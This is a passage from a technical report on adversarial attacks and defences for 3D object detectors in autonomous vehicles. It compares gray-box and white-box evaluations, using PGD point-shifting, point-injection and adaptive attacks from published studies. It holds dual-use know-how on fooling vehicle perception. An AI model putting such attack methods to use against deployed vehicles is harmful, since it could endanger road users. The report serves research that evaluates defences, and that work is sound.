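# White-box and gray-box evaluation of adversarial defences for 3D object detection

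## How 3D object detectors work, and how they are attacked and defended

A 3D object detector is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes readings from a vehicle's sensors and returns a list of 3D boxes, one for each car, pedestrian or cyclist it finds. A self-driving car's planning software relies on these boxes. But someone who knows how a neural network computes its output can search for small changes to the input that make the output badly wrong. Deliberately making such a change is called an adversarial attack. A successful attack can remove a real car from the list, put its box in the wrong place or add a box for a car that isn't there.

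Researchers have proposed many defences, which they test with either gray-box or white-box attacks. Gray-box attacks are computed against the detector alone, while white-box attacks are computed against the detector and its defence together. A defence that does well in a gray-box test may do very badly in a white-box one. Understanding why requires knowing how a sensor's scan is turned into bounding boxes and what an attacker can change along the way.

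### From a laser scan to a list of boxes

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection time gives a distance, which together with the direction of the pulse locates one point in space. One sweep of the surroundings produces a point cloud, which is an unordered list of points, each with x, y and z coordinates and usually the strength of the reflection.

Most attack and defence experiments use three public collections of such scans. KITTI, from 2012, was recorded with a single 64-beam sensor driven around Karlsruhe. It has 7,481 training and 7,518 test scans, according to its benchmark page, *Object Detection Evaluation*. Its labels cover only objects in the front camera's view. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) released 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with a 32-beam LiDAR, six cameras and five radars.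 *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) described the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each from three American cities, recorded with five LiDARs, and about 12 million labelled 3D boxes. Sun and colleagues counted on average 120,000 points per frame in KITTI, 34,000 in nuScenes and 177,000 in Waymo. Point density falls with distance, and a labelled object in nuScenes may contain up to 12,000 points at 3 metres from the car but no more than 100 at 80 metres.

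Convolutional networks, the standard tool for images, need a regular grid, which a point cloud lacks. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) converts the point cloud into a grid that such a network can process.

1. The detector keeps the points up to 70.4 metres ahead and 40 metres to either side, and lays a grid of 16-centimetre squares over the ground. Every point goes into the vertical column, or pillar, above its square. That makes 220,000 pillars, of which only 6,000 to 9,000 contain anything.
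2. Each point now gets nine values: its three coordinates and its reflectance, its three offsets from the mean of all points in the pillar, and its two horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre.
3. A small network layer turns the nine values of each point into 64 features. For each feature the detector keeps the largest value among the points of the pillar, so that every pillar ends up with 64 numbers however many points it held.
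4. The detector puts these numbers back at the pillar's place on the ground. The result is a top-down picture of the scene with 64 channels instead of three colours, and an ordinary 2D convolutional network processes it.
5. At each place in the picture the last part of the network, the detection head, compares the features with template boxes (for a car, 1.6 by 3.9 by 1.5 metres, in two orientations). It outputs a score for the class and corrections to the template's position, size and heading. A final step deletes boxes that overlap a better-scoring one.

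A finished detection consists of seven numbers (three for the centre, three for the size and one for the heading), a class and a confidence score.

Other detectors divide the space along all three axes into small boxes called voxels. SECOND, a widely used voxel-based detector, uses voxels of 5 by 5 by 10 centimetres in its standard setting. Most voxel-based detectors average the points in each voxel, then run a 3D convolution over the voxels that are not empty. Point-based detectors such as PointRCNN and 3DSSD don't use a grid. They sample a well-spread set of points from the cloud, group each with its neighbours within a fixed radius, and predict bounding boxes from these groups. This keeps the exact geometry but takes more time (see the survey by Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022, *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*). PV-RCNN and its relatives combine voxels and points.

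A camera pixel gives colour and direction but not distance. Many camera detectors therefore compute bird's-eye-view features (BEV features), a top-down map similar to the pillar image above. One method, lift-splat-shoot, estimates the probability of each of a series of depths for every pixel, spreads the pixel's features along its line of sight in proportion to these probabilities, and projects them onto a grid on the ground. BEVFormer starts from the grid instead, projecting reference points above each cell into the camera images and collecting the features found there. A fusion detector may also compute a BEV map from LiDAR and combine the two maps, or it may combine the sensors earlier, for instance by attaching to each LiDAR point the class of the pixel it falls on.

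### How researchers score a detector

Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual measure of how well a predicted box fits a real one. It is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Suppose the detector gets the size and heading of a car right but places the box 40 centimetres too far forward. For the template car, which is 3.9 metres long, the boxes share 3.5 metres of length and cover 4.3, so the IoU is 0.81. The same error on a pedestrian box 0.8 metres long gives 0.4 divided by 1.2, or 0.33. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian, so the car counts as found but the pedestrian does not.

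In nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU. A small shift reduces a small object's IoU to zero, which makes camera detectors hard to compare because their position errors are larger. The distance thresholds are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and both of the misplaced boxes above would pass all four. An attack that only shifts boxes slightly can therefore look serious on KITTI and harmless on nuScenes.

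Average precision (AP) combines two quantities. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Going down the list of predictions from the most confident to the least, one obtains a precision p for each recall r, and AP is the area under that curve, with each precision replaced by the best one available at the same or a higher recall:

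$$AP = 100\int_0^1 \max\{\,p(r') : r' \ge r\,\}\,dr$$

In a scene with four real cars, a detector might make five predictions that are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half, and 3/4 up to a recall of three quarters. The detector misses the fourth car, so average precision (AP) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 68.75 per cent. If an attack changes the list to wrong, right, wrong, wrong and right, AP falls to 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 22.5 per cent. The detector still finds two cars, but false boxes with higher confidence now rank above them.

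Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over the classes. If pedestrians and cyclists in the example had APs of 50 and 61.25 per cent on clean data and 10 and 12.5 per cent under attack, mAP would fall from 60 to 15. The mAP ratio is the second figure divided by the first, here 25 per cent. It allows a comparison between detectors of unequal accuracy, though it hides how good the detector was to begin with, so the clean mAP should always stand beside it. (Some studies count the share of attacked objects on which the attack succeeds, the attack success rate, instead.)

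### Shifting, removing and adding points

In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) adapted three attacks from earlier work on classifying single objects and ran them on eight detectors. All three attacks are digital, meaning that the attacker edits the recorded point cloud and may not be able to reproduce the same change with hardware on a street. They also need the gradient of the detector's loss. The loss, which training minimises, is a sum of errors in class, position, size and heading. Its gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each coordinate of each point changes. An attacker who has the detector's weights can compute this gradient in one backward pass.

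The shifting attack moves existing points, none of them further than a perturbation budget ε. Its strongest version in the study uses projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the clean cloud X with a small random displacement and repeats

$$X^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\left(X^{t} - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla J(X^{t})}{\lVert \nabla J(X^{t})\rVert_2}\right), \qquad J = -L_{det} + \lambda D$$

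Here L_det is the detection loss, D measures how far the cloud has moved from the original, λ sets the weight of that penalty, and α is the step size. Because the loss enters J with a minus sign, a step that lowers J raises the detector's error. The clipping step then looks at each point separately. If p is the point's original position and p̂ the new one,

$$\mathrm{clip}(\hat p) = \begin{cases}\hat p & \text{if } \lVert \hat p - p\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\\[4pt] p + \epsilon\,\dfrac{\hat p - p}{\lVert \hat p - p\rVert_2} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

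If the budget ε is 10 centimetres, a point moved 9 centimetres forward and 12 sideways is 15 centimetres from its original position, so clipping reduces the shift to 6 centimetres forward and 8 sideways. Zhang and colleagues used 40 steps of ε/30 each and kept ε to at most 10 centimetres, since larger shifts visibly deform the objects. They argue that such errors are plausible even without an attacker, because real sensors misjudge distances. This only partly justifies the size of the shifts, since the LiDAR in nuScenes has a stated accuracy of 2 centimetres, and it does not explain their direction, because sensor noise does not align with a neural network's gradient.

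The removing attack measures each point's importance by the length of its gradient. The attacker deletes the most important points, recomputes the gradient and repeats, for ten rounds, removing at most 2 per cent of the cloud in total. The adding attack copies the most important points (164 on KITTI and 500 on Waymo) and then moves only the copies, using the same kind of iteration.

The following mAP ratios are for KITTI with a shift of 10 centimetres, 2 per cent of points removed, or 164 points added with a freedom of 30 centimetres.

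| Detector | Representation | Shifting | Removing | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | 70.80 | 67.92 | 85.50 |
| PointPillars | pillars | 7.28 | 65.14 | 89.80 |
| PV-RCNN | points and voxels | 49.80 | 63.21 | 90.56 |
| PointRCNN | points | 14.44 | 68.49 | 72.86 |
| Average of all eight | | 47.29 | 62.50 | 81.89 |

The attack cut PointPillars' mAP from 67.22 per cent to 4.89 per cent, about 7.3 per cent of its original value. (The paper's text gives this ratio as 72.82 per cent, a slip of the decimal point.) The cause seems to lie in step 2 of the walk-through above. When Zhang and colleagues left out the offsets and fed the pillars only coordinates and reflectance, the ratio under the same attack was 64.25 per cent. Changing the width of the pillars hardly helped. The offsets may be vulnerable because a point in a pillar 16 centimetres wide is at most 8 centimetres from the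 centre in either horizontal direction, so a shift of 10 centimetres can turn one offset into almost any other.

The good figure for SECOND deserves more suspicion. SECOND averages the points in each voxel, which gives them all the same gradient, so PGD pushes them all the same way and cannot tailor the shift to each point. A shifted point may also cross into the next voxel, and the gradient does not account for that jump. When Zhang and colleagues reassigned the shifted points to voxels, as a real detector would, PGD at 10 centimetres left SECOND with 93.77 per cent of its mAP, and at 7 centimetres the detector scored slightly better than on clean data. The ratio fell to the 70.80 per cent in the table only when they reversed the direction of every step. Since the attack worked better with the gradient reversed, the gradient is a poor guide to the worst an attacker could do, and Zhang and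 colleagues decline to conclude that voxel-based detectors are more robust.

Later work supports that caution. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) argue that sorting points into voxels or pillars often filters out the point-by-point noise of classical attacks such as PGD, and they chose attacks made for LiDAR detectors. One of these attacks lowers the detector's confidence in its boxes by shifting, removing or adding points. Against CenterPoint, a voxel-based detector, on nuScenes, shifting points cut the AP for cars by 65.5 per cent, removing them by 15.1 per cent and adding them by 3.9 per cent. Shifting again did the most damage and adding the least. But Chandorkar and colleagues find large voxel-based detectors more susceptible to shifted coordinates than pillar-based ones, which is nearly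 the opposite of the table above. The two studies used different detectors and datasets, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but the choice of attack probably explains much of the reversal.

Robustness also depends on the dataset. Under the same 10-centimetre PGD attack, another voxel-based detector, PDV, kept 61.61 per cent of its mAP on KITTI and 84.37 per cent on Waymo, a difference Zhang and colleagues attribute to Waymo's denser point clouds. Model size made little difference among their eight detectors, which have between 2.6 and 64 million parameters. Current models are much larger. *STELLAR* (2026) describes detectors of up to 500 million parameters trained on more than 50 million driving examples, and these percentages are untested at that scale. The limited evidence on newer designs suggests they are no more robust, since Chandorkar and colleagues found two recent detectors,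 PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, as vulnerable as their predecessors.

### The families of defence

Fixed input transformations rotate, flip, rescale or resample the point cloud before detection to try to disrupt the attacker's arrangement of points, then reverse the change on the predicted boxes where necessary. Purification tries to restore a clean input, or clean features inside the network, using methods that range from deleting stray points to running a second neural network trained to remove the disturbance. Adversarial training includes attacked scans in the training data so that the detector learns to find the objects in them. Plausibility checks reject detections that break physical rules, such as a "car" that casts no shadow in the LiDAR data behind it. Randomised or changing detectors vary the model or its settings over time, so an attack computed on one version may fail on the version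 that is running.

With each of these families of defences, the system in the vehicle is no longer the bare detector whose gradient the attacker used. If an old attack does less damage, the defence may have removed the weakness, or the attack may be less effective only because it was computed for a different system.

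## What the attacker knows: white-box, gray-box and black-box

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can change and knows. What the attacker knows determines which function they can search for weaknesses. An attacker who has a copy of only the detector can search only that copy. If the vehicle also runs a filter in front of the detector, the shifts to the input that do the most damage to the copy may have little effect on the vehicle.

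### The attacks as search problems

Let f be the detector, x a clean scan, y the list of real boxes in it, and L the detection loss. Let T be a defence that alters the point cloud before detection, for instance by deleting stray points. The defended system returns f(T(x)). The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, which lists one displacement per point and must belong to a set B of permitted perturbations. With a budget of 10 centimetres, B contains every perturbation that moves no point more than 10 centimetres.

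A gray-box attacker has f but not T, and therefore looks for

$$\delta_{gray} = \arg\max_{\delta \in B} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The vehicle then computes f(T(x+δ_gray)), a quantity that played no part in the search. A white-box attacker has both f and T, and looks for

$$\delta_{white} = \arg\max_{\delta \in B} L\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

Here the attacker searches the same function that the vehicle runs. (For attacks that add or remove points, replace x+δ with any point cloud the budget allows. Nothing else changes.)

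A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights of f, so it cannot compute f's gradient. It can instead compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on f, or it can use trial and error. LiDAttack, the black-box method in *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a software framework for testing LiDAR models, takes the second approach, using only the detector's output on altered point clouds. It improves these clouds with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most damaging ones, and with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a less damaging cloud to escape a local optimum.

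Both formulas apply the shift before the defence because the attacker edits what the sensor delivers. The order makes no difference for a rotation, because turning a shifted scan gives the same result as turning the scan first and then applying shifts of the same length in the rotated directions. The order matters a great deal for a filter that deletes outliers. If the shift comes first, the filter removes any point that moves too far, but an attacker who could move points after filtering would in effect face no filter. Zhang and colleagues write that their informed attackers started from the transformed point cloud, which leaves the order unclear for their filters, although their formula for random noise puts the shift first.

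Some defences act inside or after the detector, so we write g for the whole defended system, from the raw scan to the final list of boxes. With purification inside the network, g consists of the detector's early layers, the purifier and the remaining layers. With a plausibility check, g is the detector followed by a step that deletes suspicious boxes. The gray-box attacker still maximises the loss of f, while the white-box attacker maximises the loss of g.

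Adversarial training is different because it has no separate component that an attacker could overlook. Retraining replaces the old weights θ with new weights θ′ in the same network. The gray-box attacker holds the old weights and the white-box attacker the new ones:

$$\delta_{gray} = \arg\max_{\delta \in B} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big), \qquad \delta_{white} = \arg\max_{\delta \in B} L\big(f_{\theta'}(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

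The vehicle runs the new weights in either case, so the gray-box test is a transfer attack from the old detector to the new one. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained detectors on scans that they had attacked with PGD at a budget of 5 centimetres, taking one step per scan to save time. If a tester attacks the original detector and feeds the altered scans to the retrained one, the result shows whether retraining removed the old weaknesses. To find out whether the retrained detector has weaknesses of its own, the tester must compute a new attack using that detector's gradients.

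### Why the white-box attack does at least as much damage

Suppose that both attackers have the same budget and that the white-box attacker's search is perfect, meaning that it really finds the maximum. The gray-box perturbation also lies within B. It is therefore one of the candidates that the white-box attacker has considered, and

$$L\big(g(x+\delta_{white}),\, y\big) = \max_{\delta \in B} L\big(g(x+\delta),\, y\big) \;\ge\; L\big(g(x+\delta_{gray}),\, y\big)$$

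The inequality holds for every scan, so it also holds for the average over a dataset. The proof doesn't depend on how the gray-box attacker found δ_gray, so the inequality also covers black-box attacks, random sensor noise within the budget, and no attack (δ = 0).

A small invented example shows what the inequality means for a defence's reputation. Suppose the budget allows only three perturbations.

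| Perturbation | Loss of the bare detector | Loss of the defended system |
|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | 9 | 2 |
| δ₂ | 6 | 7 |
| δ₃ | 4 | 3 |

The gray-box attacker picks δ₁, which causes the greatest loss on the bare detector but a loss of only 2 on the defended system, so the defence seems to have cut the loss from 9 to 2. But the white-box attacker picks δ₂ and causes a loss of 7, so the defence has lowered the worst-case loss only from 9 to 7.

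The gap can be anything from zero upwards. It is zero if the defence does nothing, or if the perturbation that hurts the bare detector most also hurts the defended system most. The proof also doesn't show that the defended system is better than the bare detector, since a defence could raise the worst-case loss, as it would if the 7 in the table were 11. Something like this may have happened to SECOND, which kept 70.80 per cent of its mAP under PGD without a defence. It kept 61.43 per cent when Zhang and colleagues added a filter that removes outlying points and accounted for the filter in the attack.

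Gray-box attacks are also not always stronger than black-box ones. A gray-box attacker has exact gradients, but of the detector without its defence. A black-box attacker who can send scans to the running vehicle software sees the output of g itself, defence included, even without knowing that there is a defence. Which attack does more damage depends on how much the defence changes the detector's behaviour and how many queries the black-box attacker can make.

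Some defences draw random numbers, for instance to decide which points to drop. Let r be the random seed and L_r(δ) the loss of the defended system under that seed. An attacker who knows everything except the seed can do no better than maximise the average loss over seeds. Compared with an attacker who knows the seed and with one who doesn't know the defence, the order is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_{\delta \in B} L_r(\delta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\delta \in B} \mathbb{E}_r\big[L_r(\delta)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[L_r(\delta_{gray})\big]$$

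The left-hand inequality holds because an attacker who knows the seed could ignore it and use the perturbation that is best on average. The right-hand inequality follows from the earlier proof, with the average loss in place of the loss. In practice the attacker estimates the average. Against a defence that adds random noise to every coordinate, Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient on several noisy copies of the scan, scaled each to length one and moved the points along their mean. This technique is called expectation over transformation.

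### Two limits of the proof

No attacker has a perfect search method. PGD, for example, stops after a fixed number of steps, and the perturbation it has found by then may not be the most damaging one within the budget.

The effect appears in a comparison of two sets of results from Zhang and colleagues, who combined eight detectors with seven defences that alter the point cloud. They attacked each combination twice with a budget of 10 centimetres, once ignoring the defence and once taking it into account. The informed attack did more damage in 47 of the 56 combinations and less in the other nine, by 0.1 to 2.8 points of mAP ratio. The largest exception was PV-RCNN with a defence that enlarges the scan by 2.5 per cent. PV-RCNN kept 48.38 per cent of its mAP under the uninformed attack and 51.18 per cent under the informed one. None of the nine exceptions involved flipping or rotation. Three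 involved rounding coordinates to the nearest centimetre, which barely alters the scan, so the two attacks had almost the same target and small differences in the search probably decided which did more damage.

These exceptions don't refute the inequality, because an attacker who knows both the detector and the defence can also compute the gray-box perturbation and would use it wherever it works better. So for those nine combinations, the lower of the two scores is the better estimate of white-box robustness.

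A search can also fail so badly that the detector scores higher under attack than on clean data. A perfect attack can never make the loss smaller than it was on clean data, because leaving the scan unchanged is always within the budget. Yet SECOND's mAP rose slightly under PGD at 7 centimetres. Reversing the steps helped the attack in SECOND's standard setting, but it does not always help. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged the voxels to 20 by 20 by 40 centimetres, PGD at 10 centimetres left 89.55 per cent of the mAP with ordinary steps and 101.78 per cent with reversed steps.

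An attack made without access to the detectors reduced mAP more than direct PGD did on four of the eight. The researchers computed perturbations on a segmentation network, which assigns a class to each point instead of drawing boxes, and applied them to the detectors with the same 10-centimetre budget. SECOND kept 48.09 per cent of its mAP under this transferred attack and 70.80 per cent under direct PGD. The corresponding figures were 59.95 and 80.24 per cent for Voxel-RCNN, 47.43 and 75.11 for Part-A², and 43.20 and 49.80 for PV-RCNN. Direct PGD therefore failed to find the worst case for these four detectors, even though the attacker had all their weights. Gradient masking can cause this kind of failure, and adding a defence can introduce gradient masking to a detector that had none.

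The proof's other limit is that it concerns the loss, while studies usually report mAP. The strongest attack by one measure can differ from the strongest by the other, even when the search is perfect. An example is a scene with two cars, each 3.9 metres long, and two possible attacks.

- One attack pushes both predicted boxes 60 centimetres forward. Each box still overlaps its car with an IoU of 3.3 divided by 4.5, or 0.73. KITTI's threshold for cars is 0.7, so both count as found and AP stays at 100 per cent.
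- The other attack pushes one box 80 centimetres forward and leaves the other alone. The IoU of the shifted box is 3.1 divided by 4.7, or 0.66, so the detector has missed a car and AP is at most 50 per cent.

If the loss is the sum of the position errors, an attacker who maximises it will move both boxes by 0.6 metres rather than one box by 0.8, because the total error is 1.2 metres instead of 0.8. Squaring the errors gives the same choice, 0.72 against 0.64. But moving both boxes does not lower AP, while moving one box halves it. A gray-box attacker might find the more harmful attack by chance.

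AP also ranks the boxes from all scans in one list by confidence, just as the earlier example ranked five predictions from a single scene. How much a false box lowers AP depends on how many correct boxes elsewhere in the dataset rank below it, and an attack that works on one scan at a time doesn't account for those boxes. A gray-box mAP slightly below the white-box mAP therefore doesn't prove there was an error, but one far below it suggests that the white-box search failed.

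### Other meanings of "gray-box"

Several studies of defences use "gray-box" in the sense given above. *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (Folz, Palacio and colleagues, 2018) defines a gray-box attacker as one who knows the classifier but not the defence. *DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) does the same. Its defence rebuilds an image from the classifier's internal features and rejects the image if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The gray-box adversary knows the unprotected model but is unaware that a defence is in place, while the white-box adversary also knows the defence's structure, parameters and mechanism. For point clouds of single objects, *Ada3Diff* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction between an attacker who knows only the classifier and one who also knows the purifier in front of it.

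This setting is still slightly ambiguous, because the attacker may not know that a defence exists, or may know that there is one but not which. An attacker who suspects a defence can look for perturbations that survive many kinds of processing, and would be harder to stop. Liu and colleagues exclude that attacker, while the wording in *Ada3Diff* allows it.

Folz and colleagues also describe a case that reverses the usual arrangement. Their defence is an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs the image before classification. In one version, the defender lets the attacker see the gradients of the autoencoder and classifier together, then removes the autoencoder and runs the classifier alone. The attacker knows more than the running system contains but optimises a different function from the one in use, and this mismatch is what makes an attack gray-box. To measure the difference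 between the two functions, the researchers compared where in an image the gradients are large, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns. For a ResNet-50 classifier with and without the autoencoder, the average score was only 0.17.

Work on SHIELD, a 2018 defence for image classifiers, uses the term "gray-box" differently. SHIELD compresses random blocks of the image at four JPEG quality levels and combines the votes of four networks. Its developers tested it against a gray-box attacker who knew the networks' architecture but neither their weights nor the defence. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019), Cornelius, Das and colleagues tested it again, considering separately whether the attacker knows the networks' architecture, their weights, the defence strategy and its parameters. They added two gray-box attackers who both know the defence and its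 settings. One also has the weights of some of the four networks. The other has no weights and must train substitute networks on compressed images.

The attacker without weights is close to the opposite of the one in *DAFAR*, who has the weights but doesn't know the defence. In this report's terms, SHIELD's original attacker is black-box, since the attack has to come from other networks. Scores from two papers with "gray-box" in their abstracts may not be comparable, because the attacker may not know the defence in one and may not have the weights in the other.

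SHIELD was much less effective against an attacker who knew how it worked. Its developers had reported that attacks reduced accuracy by 16.3 per cent with the defence and by 57.19 per cent without it. Cornelius and colleagues gave their white-box attacker everything except control over the random choice of compression levels, which the attack averaged out. After 20 steps of PGD, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 16 out of 255, SHIELD classified only 17 of 1,000 attacked images correctly. It gave 643 of them the attacker's chosen label, which was always the one the system had considered least likely. The attacker's knowledge does not account for all of the difference, because the original tests had not included PGD.

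In the same study, Cornelius and colleagues also trained SHIELD's four networks from scratch. SHIELD's developers had made all four by retraining one pre-trained network, and their weights remained similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64. Training from scratch lowered the similarity to 0.42 and the white-box attacker's success rate from 64.3 to 48.9 per cent. The networks trained from scratch were also less vulnerable in gray-box tests. If 3D detectors behave the same way, an attack built on the old weights should work better on a detector fine-tuned from them than on one trained from scratch. A good gray-box score for the detector trained from scratch would then be partly due to its different starting weights.

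*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is the current edition of a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes to standardise such terms. It defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. It also classes adaptive attacks, where the attacker knows the mitigations, as white-box. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may at most be able to query the model. Gray-box covers everything in between. Its examples of gray-box attackers include one who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data.

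NIST's definition of white-box agrees with the one used here, because a defence in front of the detector is part of the system. But its gray-box category covers a range of partial knowledge, and knowing the detector but not the defence is only one case. Taken literally, the taxonomy also classes an attacker as gray-box if they have the weights of both the detector and the defence but have never seen the training data. Lacking the training data hardly matters for PGD, since the gradient depends only on the weights, the scan and its labels. It matters more to an attacker without the weights, who needs data to train a substitute model.

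*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a survey, gives "gray-box" another meaning. An attack can count as gray-box if the attacker has all the model's internal parameters but doesn't use all of them to construct the attack, so the label depends on how the attacker uses that knowledge. The survey found very few point-cloud attacks that their inventors called gray-box.

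Most work on 3D attacks involves no defence, so it needs only two terms, white-box and black-box. In *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024), white-box means full knowledge of the victim model's structure and weights. *LiDAR-SHIELD* classifies attacks by their access to the detector, listing the shifting, removing and adding of points as white-box and LiDAttack as black-box. These labels are clear as long as the detector is the whole system. If a researcher adds a defence and keeps the attack's old label, "white-box" still refers only to knowledge of the detector, although the vehicle now runs the detector with a defence.

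"Adaptive" and "white-box" also differ in meaning, although Liu and colleagues treat them as synonyms. The SHIELD attacker who trains substitute networks on compressed images has adapted to the defence without having its weights. Conversely, a tester who has all the weights may run standard PGD through the defended system without adapting the attack. If the defence contains a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, that test may find few adversarial examples.

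### A white-box attacker who does not know the defence

In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) defend LiDAR detectors against forged cars, which an attacker creates by injecting up to 200 points into a scan. They add a second network that runs alongside the detector, divides the scene into pillars one metre wide and classifies the points in each pillar as part of a real object or not. If too few pillars under a predicted box are classified as real, the system deletes the box.

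The researchers assume a white-box attacker, who knows the detector's architecture and parameters. Two of the three attacks in their main experiments use this knowledge. One injects points at random within a chosen area and adjusts them with the detector's gradient to raise its confidence score for a car. The other computes the shape of a small object that the detector classifies as a car. The paper calls both attacks white-box, which is correct for the detector alone, but they are gray-box for the defended system because neither takes the second network into account. The third attack copies the sparse points of a partly hidden real car and places them close in front of the vehicle. It uses no model, so it is black-box for both the detector and the defended system.

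The definitions therefore classify the evaluation clearly only if we specify which part of the system "white-box" refers to. A reader who took the label at face value would wrongly conclude that the defence had survived a test that the main experiments didn't include.

Xiao and colleagues ran such a test separately, as an adaptive attack. Only this attack is white-box in the sense used here. The attacker knows that the second network exists and, in the worst case, also knows its structure and parameters. The attack raises both the detector's confidence in the forged car and the second network's score for it. The defence still removed many of the forgeries.

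The comparison with the earlier attack doesn't cleanly measure how much the extra knowledge helps, for two reasons. First, the researchers replaced the earlier attack's single-step method with PGD, so the attacker gained a stronger search as well as more knowledge. Second, the attack maximises two scores together, whereas the running system first needs a confident detection and then counts how many pillars pass a threshold. A perturbation can raise the combined score without getting the forged car past both stages, so the attack may fall short of the worst case in the definition even though the attacker has white-box knowledge.

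### What each attacker holds

In the table below, "optional" means that the attack can proceed without the item, and a dash means that the source doesn't specify. If the defence retrains the detector, the gray-box attacker's weights are those from before retraining, and the new weights count as parameters of the defence. White-box attackers have two rows because a system may draw a new random seed for every scan, which nobody can know in advance.

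| Attacker | Detector weights | Existence of defence | Design of defence | Parameters of defence | Random seed | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, by queries | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Black-box, by transfer | no | no | no | no | no | optional |
| Gray-box | yes | no | no | no | no | optional |
| White-box, seed unknown | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| White-box, seed known | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
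| SHIELD's original "gray-box" | no, only architecture | no | no | no | no | – |
| "Gray-box" without weights in Cornelius and colleagues | no, only architecture | yes | yes | yes | no | – |
| "Gray-box" with some weights in Cornelius and colleagues | some | yes | yes | yes | no | – |
| "White-box" in Xiao and colleagues, main tests | yes | no | no | no | no | – |
| "Adaptive" in Xiao and colleagues, worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |

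## Why knowing the defence changes the score: rotating, flipping and resampling the point cloud

Zhang and colleagues tested 56 combinations of detector and defence under both gray-box and white-box attacks. The gap between the two scores was widest for PointPillars with a rotated scan. Without the rotation, PointPillars kept 7.28 per cent of its clean mAP under attack. Rotating each scan by 22.5 degrees before detection raised this to 59.52 per cent when the attack did not account for the rotation (gray-box), but only to 7.66 per cent when it did (white-box).

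### The same defences under two attacks

Both attacks used 40 steps of PGD and shifts of up to 10 centimetres on KITTI's 3,769 validation scans. The defended systems transformed each scan in one of these ways before detection:

- Rotation turns the scan 22.5 degrees clockwise about the vertical axis.
- Flipping mirrors the scan.
- Scaling enlarges it by 2.5 per cent.
- Random sampling keeps 95 per cent of the points.
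- Added noise changes every coordinate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.
- Rounding moves every coordinate to the nearest whole centimetre.
- Outlier removal sorts the points into 20 clusters and deletes those more than three standard deviations from the centre of their cluster.

Zhang and colleagues call the white-box test "adaptive". They report its results only for individual detectors, so the white-box averages below are arithmetic means of their figures. All numbers are mAP ratios in per cent.

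| Transformation | Eight detectors, gray-box | Eight detectors, white-box | PointPillars, gray-box | PointPillars, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.29 | 47.29 | 7.28 | 7.28 |
| Rotation | 59.88 | 47.80 | 59.52 | 7.66 |
| Flipping | 57.38 | 47.13 | 41.73 | 8.62 |
| Scaling | 54.14 | 47.51 | 52.13 | 7.71 |
| Random sampling | 51.69 | 47.48 | 9.46 | 7.51 |
| Added noise | 48.49 | 45.87 | 14.08 | 6.83 |
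| Rounding | 48.03 | 47.59 | 11.53 | 7.75 |
| Outlier removal | 47.75 | 44.21 | 9.38 | 7.08 |

Rotation gained 12.6 points on average in the gray-box test and half a point in the white-box test, where no other transformation did better. In 25 of the 56 combinations of detector and transformation, the defended system scored lower under the white-box attack than the detector did with no defence. Added noise and outlier removal account for 14 of those 25.

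PointPillars accounts for about half of rotation's gain in the gray-box average and four fifths of scaling's. Over the other seven detectors, rotation raised the average from 53.0 to 59.9 per cent, but scaling raised it only to 54.4. Flipping helped PDV, 3DSSD and PointRCNN more than rotation did, and random sampling was best for PV-RCNN.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how the detectors score on clean scans with the transformations switched on, so the ratios combine protection against the attack with any accuracy lost to the transformation itself. That loss may not be trivial. A car 60 metres ahead and 20 metres to the right ends up 41 metres to the right after the rotation, beyond the 40 metres that PointPillars covers on either side, so the detector would miss it even without an attack.

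### What a rotation does to a carefully tuned perturbation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gray-box gains to the transformations mitigating the "unnatural patterns" of an attack, but they don't explain how this happens. The explanation that follows is this report's inference from the design of the detectors and the published figures.

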